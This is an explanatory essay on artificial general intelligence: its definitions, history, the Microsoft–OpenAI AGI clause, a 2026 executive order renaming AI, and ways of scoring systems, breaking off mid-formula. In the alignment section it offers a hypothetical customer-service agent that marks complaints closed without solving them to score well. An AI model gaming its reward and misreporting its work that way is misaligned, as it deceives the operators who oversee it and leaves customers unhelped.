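# Artificial General Intelligence as a Research Goal: What It Means, Whether and When It Could Come, and the Case for Safety Work

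## What artificial general intelligence means as a research goal

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Some researchers would accept ordinary human competence at most intellectual work as AGI, while others would require a system to beat every human expert. The research goal is to build a single system that can do, or can learn to do, whatever a person does by thinking, rather than separate programs for tasks such as playing chess and reading X-rays.

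Several of the largest AI companies now openly work towards AGI. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI* that human-level AGI has gone in about ten years from far-fetched speculation to a concrete target for the next ten. They work at Google DeepMind, one of the companies with that target, so their remark is better evidence of what the companies intend than of what they will achieve.

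### Narrow AI, general AI and level of skill

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was a narrow AI because it could only play chess. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is general, at least in the sense of being broad. It can translate a letter, find the fault in a computer program, explain a tax form and play chess, though usually much worse than Deep Blue did. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) distinguishes narrow AI from AGI by adaptability: a narrow system performs one function at human level or better but cannot adjust to new goals and contexts, whereas an AGI could learn and perform almost any intellectual task that a human can.

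A program's breadth and its level of skill vary separately, so programs can't all be ranked on one scale from narrow and weak to general and highly skilled. George Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), an article for Scientific American, that calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as the example of a "virtuoso" narrow system, meaning one that performs at the 99th percentile.

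The virtuoso label comes from a scale that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reproduces the scale's two definitions. Performance is how a system compares with human-level performance on a task. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a target threshold of performance. A system might attempt a hundred kinds of office task and do ninety of them as well as a beginner, forty as well as a typical professional and five as well as the best in the trade. Whether it counts as general depends on which of those three standards is used as the threshold, and the system's abilities don't determine which one to use.

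This partly explains why Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived, on the grounds that the language models of the time did things nobody had directly trained them to do. Three years and many stronger models later, other veterans of the field still disagree. Musser quotes one of them, Joscha Bach, who objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet first. Bach is asking for efficient learning in addition to breadth and skill.

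"General" does not mean unlimited. Ben Goertzel, the researcher who did most to spread the term AGI, concedes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than others. The same is true of people, who are the standard for AGI. Superintelligence (ASI) goes beyond that standard, and Genewein and colleagues describe it informally as a system more intelligent and capable than large organisations of humans.

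### Where the goal came from

Researchers have wanted to build machines with general intelligence since the field began. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (August 1955), McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues proposed that ten people study the subject at Dartmouth College for two months the following summer. They conjectured that one can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these goals in a summer.

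They also thought that the main obstacle was a shortage of good programs, and that machine capacity mattered less. Seventy years later, both seem to have mattered. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, and that better algorithms have added the equivalent of roughly another threefold a year.

By the early 1970s it was clear that the founders had badly underestimated the problem, and funding agencies pushed researchers towards applied work. Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's rules of thumb, but dried up again at the end of the decade. Through the 1990s mainstream researchers worked mainly on sub-problems with checkable results, such as speech recognition, and many avoided the phrase "human-level". Goertzel told Musser that "people thought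 you were a nutcase" if you talked about building real thinking machines in those years.

The term appeared during this lean period, in 1997, when Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races written for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. Most of the paper concerns self-replicating molecular factories, and AI comes in near the end as another route to a war economy that runs itself. By advanced artificial general intelligence, Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can take over from human intelligence in essentially "any phase of industrial or military operations". They had to be able to replace human brains in jobs such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle, but they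 did not have to be conscious.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes this definition without the words "industrial or military". This small omission makes Gubrud seem interested in cognition for its own sake, when he defined AGI by the work it could do.

The term was also coined a second time, independently of Gubrud. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful AI under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would annoy people, since narrow AI is real too. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel gives two reasons for not using "strong AI", the phrase that the futurist Ray Kurzweil favoured. Its opposite is "weak AI", which would be an insulting name for Deep Blue, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for the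 thesis that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Legg's suggestion did not thrill Goertzel, who recalled in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that it lacked pizazz. He remembers the exchange as happening around 2002 and the book as appearing in 2005, while Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, give 2001 and 2007.

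Unlike Gubrud's definition, the book's did not mention jobs. It required a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, the ability to solve complex problems in a variety of contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was built. So from the start the term covered two ideas, one about replacing human workers and one about a kind of mind.

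The small community around the book held a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006 and has run an annual AGI conference since 2008, when it met in Memphis. Legg took the goal into industry when he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Google bought the company in 2014. OpenAI, founded in 2015, also made AGI its stated end goal. TechRadar's *How Arthur C Clarke predicted the rise of AGI* (2026) quotes OpenAI's definition as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", which is nearer to Gubrud's definition than to Goertzel's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI in the traditional sense. In September 2026, according to Musser, OpenAI said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its new model, Astra.

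Musser notes that for decades, whenever a program mastered chess or Go, the field redefined intelligence to exclude machines, but the leading companies are now trying to erase the boundary between human and machine intelligence. They also have a financial stake in where that boundary is drawn, which is a reason to ask any company that uses the term "AGI" which threshold it means.

### How developers build current models, and what alignment means

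Developers build today's leading models in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, they give a neural network (a large mathematical function with billions or more adjustable numbers) an enormous quantity of text and have it predict each next word, or fragment of a word, from the words before. After each error, the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the right continuation slightly more probable. Some knowledge of chemistry helps a model predict the next line of a chemistry answer, and Musser reports Agüera y Arcas's view that this narrow task produces broad ability because it requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar.

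A pretrained model continues text, which does not by itself make it useful. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers or takes actions that are then scored. The scorer may be a person who compares two replies, a second model that imitates such people, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Training then adjusts the numbers inside the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Genewein and colleagues suggest that this training may also ease the shortage of good human text, because the model generates its own practice material.

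Developers choose the text and the scoring, and get whatever behaviour those choices favour. They do not write the system's aims into it directly at either stage. Alignment is the work of making that behaviour serve the aims that the designers or users intended, and misalignment is the failure to do so. For example, a company might train a customer-service agent and score it by the number of complaints it closes. The agent could score well by solving customers' problems, or by marking complaints as closed without solving them. An agent that learns the second method may be extremely competent, but it is pursuing the wrong goal, and making it more capable would not obviously help.

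Burnell and colleagues also separate what a system can do from what it will tend to do. They put alignment with human values under "propensities" and leave it out of their scheme for measuring progress toward AGI. Even a very high ability score is therefore no evidence that a system is aligned or misaligned.

### The claims that lead from AGI to safety work

People who want research now on preventing severe harm from AGI usually rely on something like the following chain. (The full argument has more premises than this.)

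1. AGI can be built.
2. It may come soon enough to matter to people making decisions today.
3. It would transform human life, and would put people beside minds of about their own level or above it.
4. Its aims may not match ours by default.
5. So safety work is worth doing now.

"Near-peer" is a descriptive label, not an established technical term, for one stage that the transformation claim covers, when AI and people are roughly matched. That stage might not last, or even occur as a distinct stage. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told Musser, and there is no particular reason for machines to stop there. Gubrud went further in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, arguing that a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably already surpass human capability, because it would not tire, would have direct access to fast calculation and databases, and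 could be copied without twenty years of schooling. He thought it realistic that AI would develop in odd, only roughly human forms and bypass human equivalence. Near-peer AI could then match people only on average, being far ahead in some abilities and behind in others.

The claim that AGI can be built depends heavily on how AGI is defined. By Agüera y Arcas's standard, people have already built it. One definition collected in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* requires a system that performs all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans, which is much harder to promise. Adding consciousness to the requirements, as Agüera y Arcas says some people now do, makes it a different question. Claims about when AGI will arrive also depend on the definition, so two forecasters who expect the same machines in the same years can give dates that are decades apart.

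Whether AGI would transform society depends only partly on how it is defined. OpenAI's definition nearly guarantees transformation, since a system that outperformed people at most paid work would almost certainly change work once employers adopted it. A definition based on cognitive ability doesn't settle the question, and Genewein and colleagues allow that AGI might turn out to be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones. But some of the change may not require AGI under any definition. The same researchers estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If that holds, a job that costs $1 billion in computation today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Work that only the richest laboratories can afford now would become widely affordable, even without a further breakthrough in what the best models can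 do.

The worry about aims depends least on the definition of AGI. It comes from the way developers train these systems, and it applies even to systems that nobody would call AGI, such as the customer-service agent above. The definition does affect the stakes. Both the 2007 book and OpenAI include autonomy in their definitions, and a more autonomous system can do more in pursuit of a wrong aim before anyone notices.

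The case for safety work requires some chance of serious harm and some reason to think that preparation takes time. It does not depend on the term "AGI", so someone who thinks AGI is a poor research goal or a muddled concept can still accept it.

The main danger with definitions of AGI is switching between them in the middle of an argument. An enthusiast might say that AGI is already here (meaning broad language models), add that AGI outperforms people at most valuable work (OpenAI's definition), and conclude that most human work is obsolete. Each premise is arguable on its own definition, but the conclusion doesn't follow because the premises use "AGI" in different senses. Sceptics can make the same mistake by defining AGI as surpassing the smartest humans in everything, observing that nothing is close, and concluding that safety research is premature, although a system well short of that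 bar might do a great deal of damage.

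## Choosing a definition

The surest way to avoid switching between senses of "AGI" is to choose one definition, write it down and use it in every claim. Definitions differ mainly in what they compare a machine with: a person, the work people do for pay, an efficient learner, or an agent facing every possible environment. Each leads to odd conclusions in some cases, and it helps to know which cases before relying on it.

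### Comparison with a person

Shane Legg, who suggested the term to Goertzel and is now Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do. His "full AGI" would cover the whole range of human thought, including what Einstein and Mozart did. He sets the minimal bar at the typical person because a lower one would admit systems that fail at things we expect anyone to do, while a higher one would exclude many people. But the definition doesn't list what people can typically do, so two careful judges can disagree about whether a system is missing anything.

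*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to supply the list. It defines an AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. The 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, who warns of catastrophic risks from AI, and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models, so the definition has support from people who often disagree. The paper takes its list of ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. The ten are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each counts for a tenth of the total score, and a system has to reach 100% to be AGI.

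But the theory describes how abilities cluster in people, and they may cluster quite differently in a machine. A person who can discuss the causes of the First World War can almost always remember this morning's conversation too, whereas a language model may only be able to discuss the history. Hendrycks and colleagues also chose equal weights to reward breadth, so quick reactions count as much as reasoning.

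Burnell and colleagues start from the same idea but choose a different set of ten faculties. They include attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking), and leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware. They also use a lower human standard, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They set no single pass mark, but they treat beating the sample's median on all ten as a sign that a system will probably do well in many real situations.

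Very few people would meet this standard, even though it sounds like a description of an ordinary person. Half of the sample beats the median on any one faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 2^10, or 1,024, would beat the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share would be higher, though still well short of half.

### Comparison with paid work

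OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An advantage of this definition is that it concerns something people outside the field care about. Data on wages and job counts already exist, and nobody has to settle what intelligence is.

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research at Stanford, had proposed something similar in his essay *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005). He wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". AI programs would pass by doing the jobs people ordinarily do, and the fraction of jobs they could do acceptably would measure progress. This standard is lower than OpenAI's, which requires machines to outperform people. It also gives a percentage that can be tracked over time instead of a yes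 or no.

Both versions depend on an economy that the machines change. Once software does nearly all translation, translation becomes cheap and makes up less of the "economically valuable work" that the next system has to do. A forecaster could avoid this by using the list of jobs as it stood in, say, 2018, but the Charter sets no such date. Laws and customs might also bar a machine from work it is able to do, such as a notary's. A company could also pass Nilsson's test with ten thousand separate programs, one for each job. Nilsson saw this and argued instead for building general systems that people could teach to do any of those jobs.

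### Efficiency in learning new skills

François Chollet, who was then an engineer at Google, objects to measuring skill at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he points out that developers can buy skill at any fixed task by building in more knowledge or supplying more practice, without making the system any better at coping with something else. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills across some range of tasks. Leaving out several refinements, his measure for one task has the shape of a fraction:

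intelligence ≈ difficulty of the generalisation achieved ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

The top of the fraction is large when the task differs a lot from anything the system has practised. The bottom grows with everything the designers built in and everything the system saw while learning. Suppose that two programs with similar starting knowledge reach the same strength at an unfamiliar board game, one after 200 games and the other after ten million. Chollet would rate the quick learner far higher. He tries to put this definition into practice with his ARC-AGI puzzles.

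The denominator is hard to estimate. When a model has been trained on much of the internet, it's often unclear whether a problem is new or a slightly altered version of something in the training text. The measure also reveals little about consequences, because a slow learner that has already learned accountancy, law and programming could still disrupt a labour market.

### Universal intelligence

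Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter went for the most abstract option in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They boiled down several dozen existing definitions to one sentence, roughly that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

The agent, π, is a complete rule for choosing an action given everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is anything that takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. V(μ,π) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which Legg and Hutter measure as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that reproduces it. Σ adds up the results over all computable environments whose total reward stays within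 that limit, and the sum, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that makes simple environments count for more. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. An agent that does well only in one very complex environment therefore scores almost zero. To score highly, it has to do well in many environments, especially the simple ones.

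Nobody can compute Υ exactly, however fast the computer. Confirming a value of K(μ) requires checking that no shorter program reproduces the environment. Some shorter programs run forever without producing an answer, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. So a researcher can lower the estimate of K by finding shorter programs, but in general can't know whether they have found the shortest. The sum also has infinitely many terms. In 2011, Legg and Joel Veness published a workable approximation that tests agents on a random sample of small environments.

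A worse problem for practical use is that program length depends on the programming language. Changing the language can add or remove a fixed number of bits, and because K is in an exponent, a difference of 20 bits changes a weight a millionfold. Jan Leike and Hutter himself concluded in 2015 that the measure is therefore subjective. Υ also doesn't define a human-level score, so it can't be used to decide whether a system is AGI unless somebody works out the score of a person.

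### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, takes the A in AGI to stand for "autonomous". In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he counts a system as AGI when it has high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is highly autonomous but does only one job. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is very capable in its field but doesn't act autonomously, and a chatbot that waits for questions can be general and intelligent without doing much on its own.

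Aguirre chose this definition for the sake of policy. He thinks people can control systems that lack at least one of the three properties, and that combining all three makes AI likely to replace people and hard to control. The definition's weak point is that autonomy is easy to add. In an afternoon, a developer can turn a broad and capable model that only answers questions into a system with all three properties by running it in a loop with access to a computer, without changing the model itself.

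### The choices behind the wording

Most differences between these definitions result from a few choices, and anyone who makes a claim about AGI has made those choices, knowingly or not.

The human standard can be a typical person, an educated one, an expert, or the best person in each field. Hendrycks and colleagues rule out a "superhuman aggregate" of educated people's combined knowledge. OpenAI's Charter is harder to place. It refers to outperforming "humans", which in radiology presumably means outperforming radiologists, since a comparison with an average person would be pointless. On that reading, the system needs professional skill in most lines of work, which no person has.

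Whether a definition includes physical work matters just as much. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills and touch because they want to measure only the mind, while Burnell and colleagues list motor movements among the outputs that a system may have to produce. The Charter does not exclude physical work, so plumbing and nursing count. Fortune (2025) paraphrased the Charter's standard as doing most economically valuable "cognitive" tasks as well as a human or better. That test is much easier because it leaves out physical work and requires a system only to match humans, whereas the Charter requires it to outperform them.

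Definitions also differ on whether to count what a system can do today or what it could learn to do. Chollet counts only the ability to learn. The Charter leaves it out, though an employer would soon notice if a system lacked it. The definition in Goertzel and Pennachin's book required it, and Hendrycks and Burnell each include it in a list of ten items.

What counts as "a system" is also less clear than it used to be. The Charter uses the plural, "systems", which a large collection of specialised programs might satisfy. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole product, including its tools and any other AI systems it calls on, because that is what people will use. They accept the awkward result that the same model counts as more intelligent when someone writes better software around it.

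The definitions from OpenAI and Aguirre require autonomy, as Goertzel and Pennachin's did. Hendrycks and colleagues test planning but do not require a system to act autonomously. Both positions are reasonable. How much a system can do unsupervised depends partly on its abilities and partly on what its owner permits, so a definition that depends on permission can stop applying to a system when someone changes a setting.

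### One system under each definition

Suppose a company sells a system named Clerk. It matches a competent professional on 85% of desk tasks, including contracts, accounts, code and customer letters, and it can work through a long assignment without supervision. But it retains nothing from one day to the next. If a manager corrects a mistake on Monday, Clerk makes it again on Tuesday.

| Definition | Is Clerk AGI? | Reason |
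|---|---|---|
| Legg, minimal AGI | No | Remembering a correction overnight is something people typically do |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | It gets nothing for storing long-term memories, so it can't score above 90% |
| OpenAI's Charter | Probably not | It matches professionals without beating them, and does no physical work |
| Nilsson | In part | It passes for jobs that consist of separate tasks and fails for those that people grow into |
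| Chollet | No | Its skills came from enormous training, and it can't keep a new one |
| Legg and Hutter | No verdict | Forgetting lowers its score, but the scale has no pass mark |
| Aguirre | Arguably | It has autonomy and breadth, and the answer turns on how much intelligence he would require |

Clerk isn't far-fetched. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, scored zero on storing long-term memories when Hendrycks and colleagues applied their test to it.

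A small change to the product could also change the verdicts. Suppose the company added a file where Clerk recorded every correction, and Clerk reread it each morning. Burnell and colleagues test the product as a whole, so the file would count, and Clerk might score much higher on their scales for learning and memory. Chollet would want to know whether Clerk had acquired a skill or only a list of reminders. A person with severe amnesia can get through a day with a notebook, but would find it hard to learn the violin that way.

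No single definition serves every purpose well. A reader who wants to know what will happen to office jobs can reasonably use Nilsson's fraction and ignore the rest. Aguirre's three properties are more useful for deciding whether Clerk needs supervision, and the ten abilities are the most informative for comparing machine minds with human ones.

### A definition worth billions: the Microsoft clause

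For about seven years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology depended on the definition of AGI. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and their agreement included a clause under which it would lose those rights once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) follows the clause's changes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The only public definition was the sentence in OpenAI's Charter, and he remarks that a contract needs something more concrete.

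In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a more concrete definition in 2023. Under that undisclosed agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. That threshold is easier to audit than "most economically valuable work", but it has very little to do with generality. Clerk might reach it without any improvement in its poor memory, and so might a narrow system that only designed profitable drugs.

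According to Fortune, OpenAI alone could declare that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so early. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. OpenAI (2025) listed the terms that still depended on the panel's decision. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would also share a fifth of its product revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. If that revenue were $50 billion a year, verification would end payments of $10 billion a year.

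It never had to, as far as anyone outside the companies knows. On 27 April 2026 they replaced the arrangement with fixed dates. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and receives its share of revenue through 2030 up to a capped total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement did not mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applied, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reported that the companies had scrapped it. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper that Microsoft "gave up exclusivity in return for certainty".

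### A definition in law: "super intelligence"

The United States government has meanwhile changed its term for artificial intelligence but, for now, kept the definition. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Federal agencies must now write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in official communications. Trump's explanation, quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, was that "it's not artificial. It's very powerful."

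The new term covers exactly what the old one covered in federal law. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* gives the definition as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. A program that recommends films fits this definition. In the research literature, superintelligence means AI far beyond human level, so Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, describes the change as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. Readers can take "super intelligence" in a federal document from after September 2026 to mean AI of any kind, unless the document defines it otherwise.

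The order could still lead to a change in the law. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to send him a proposed statutory definition. The National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* explains that the proposal must assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or supersede the existing one. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) adds that only Congress can change the statute, and that a broader or narrower wording could change which products fall under every law that relies on it. The order does not commit the White House to publishing the proposal, and no text appears to have become public by early December. On 28 November, Trump complained about a television presenter who kept saying "artificial". His post, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*, said that the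 Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make his term mandatory.

### Objections to defining AGI at all

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that human intelligence is highly specialised, so "general" is the wrong word for a machine that matches it. He supports this by counting the possible rules for turning a pattern of signals in the optic nerve into a yes or no. If each of the nerve's roughly one million fibres is either on or off, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) such rules. A brain that could store some 10^15 bits would have at most 2^(10^15) states, so it could only ever apply a vanishingly small fraction of the rules, and we don't notice the rest because we can't conceive of them.

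Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Nearly all of LeCun's rules are patternless, and nobody needs to learn them. People are impressed by the human mind because one learning system, given time and a pencil, could learn chess, calculus and aircraft design, none of which it evolved for. This seems to me a good defence of the word "general", but only if it means "very broad".

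Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, draws a different conclusion from the same observation. His paper *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that humans are not general intelligences, so human-level AI and AGI are separate targets and AGI is the higher one. He has a point under Legg and Hutter's definition, because a machine could do well in countless environments where people do very badly. The objection doesn't apply to Legg's minimal AGI or to the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, since both require only human breadth.

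Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that people can define AGI but doubt that researchers should aim for it. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), they describe several traps. The shared word creates an illusion of consensus among researchers who want different things. It lets them put off decisions about what a system is for and who should benefit, which the paper calls "generality debt". It also makes a choice of values look like a technical matter. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend more specific and more varied goals, and giving more people a say in choosing them.

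The definitions above support the complaint about consensus, because a laboratory working towards $100 billion in profit and one working towards efficient learning would build different things. The usual defence is that loose goals can still organise good work, as "curing cancer" has done for decades although cancer is many diseases. Cancer researchers, however, break that goal down into particular tumours and survival rates, which is more or less what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want. OpenAI may be moving away from the term. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that Altman's new statement of the company's principles deals less with a future AGI and more with the present.

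Another complaint is that critics raise the bar for AGI whenever a machine clears it. Douglas Hofstadter predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue then beat Kasparov, but it could only play chess. Dropping chess as a test after that was fair, because the match had shown that the test didn't measure what people thought it did. It would be unfair to say in advance that a certain performance would count as AGI and then ask for more after seeing it. The bar can also be lowered, and a company with a model to sell has a motive to lower it. Written definitions make changes in either direction visible. Willison found the Charter's sentence unchanged since at least March 2019, while the test in the contract changed from a sum of money to a panel of experts.

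The dispute over definitions may be a sign that AGI is close. A traveler leaving Madrid for Paris doesn't need to know exactly where Paris begins until they reach the suburbs. Similarly, "human-level AI" was clear enough in 1997, when every machine fell short of it by any standard. Now that systems meet some definitions and fail others, whether they count as AGI depends on the wording. The Microsoft clause fits this pattern. The two companies could accept a vague trigger in 2019, when AGI seemed remote, but by 2026 Microsoft was willing to give up exclusive rights to be free of it.

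## Measuring a system against a definition

Judging a real system by a definition of AGI requires choosing tests that fit the definition and deciding how to combine their results. Both choices can change the score substantially. The most detailed attempt so far is the one Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025.

### The ten-domain AGI score

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which has three layers. The bottom layer contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as remembering pairs of words. These are grouped into broad abilities, such as reasoning and visual processing. The top layer is a single general factor, g, which reflects that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the others. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 broad abilities in psychologist Kevin McGrew's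 2009 version of the theory. Hendrycks and colleagues, who include McGrew, leave out six, mostly physical or sensory ones such as smell and touch, and build their ten domains from the rest.

Each domain is worth ten points out of 100, split among narrower abilities within it. Reasoning about new problems, for example, has two points for deduction, four for induction, two for theory of mind (working out what somebody else knows or believes), one for planning and one for adaptation. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt many of the tasks from tests that psychologists use on people. To test theory of mind, the examiner tells the model that a can of crisps has gone mouldy and that Mary has just picked it up in a supermarket, then asks whether Mary is likely to know about the mould. The test for adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where the test-taker has to work out an unstated rule for sorting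 cards and is told only whether each choice was right. To test long-term memory storage, the examiner asks the model a day later what they talked about.

The score has no fixed set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks, sometimes name an existing dataset as a minimum, and leave graders to use the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train a model specifically to score well. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that it also allows two careful graders to reach different totals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the score with fixing its ten domains in advance, so that nobody can drop an awkward one after seeing the results. It also points out that the definition does not require a system's abilities to carry over to new conditions, and does not state whether performing well when prompted is enough.

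Hendrycks and colleagues graded two OpenAI models, with these results:

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 or 5 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
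| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 or 58 |

The abstract on the project's website gives GPT-5's score as 57%, while the paper's abstract gives 58%. The difference comes from the working memory score. The paper's summary table lists it as five points, but its four sub-scores are 2, 0, 1 and 1, which add up to four. The detailed results therefore total 57%, although a one-point difference is probably smaller than the difference between two graders' scores.

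By that count, GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points, a third of the gain, came from vision and hearing, which the version of GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues graded did not have. Another 13 came from mathematics and reasoning. Both models scored zero for memory storage. GPT-5 also scored zero for avoiding hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), for visual reasoning tasks such as mentally folding a shape, and for adaptation.

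Users may not notice some of these gaps because developers have found ways around them. A model with a large context window (the amount of text it can take into account at once) can reread a whole project every time instead of remembering it. A model with a search tool can look up facts it would otherwise get wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and fails on work that needs weeks of accumulated context, and that people who mistake it for memory will misjudge when AGI will arrive. This is the same disagreement as the one over the imaginary Clerk's file of corrections.

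The weights within the domains are harder to defend than the equal weights between them. Adaptation, perhaps the ability closest to what Chollet means by intelligence, is worth one point, the same as copying out text quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weightings could be reasonable. They warn that the total can mislead, since a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia. They also recommend publishing the ten domain scores along with the total.

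No score for a 2026 model seems to have appeared. The project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, relied on the 2025 figures. The 57% figure therefore describes a model from August 2025 rather than the present state of AI.

### Averages that punish gaps

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) accepts the ten scores but objects to combining them with an ordinary average, which lets strength in one domain make up for total failure in another. In people and in most complicated machines, a badly failing part holds back the rest, so he tries other kinds of average.

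The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, adds the ten scores and divides by ten. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root. If a system scores 60% in all ten domains, both means are 60%. If it scores 66.7% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth, the arithmetic mean is still 60%, but the geometric mean is 0% because one of the scores multiplied is zero. A smaller gap lowers the geometric mean less. Nine scores of 65% and one of 15% also have an arithmetic mean of 60%, and their geometric mean is 56%. Their harmonic mean, which is ten divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, is lower still, at 49%.

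These are all cases of one formula:

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10]^(1/p)

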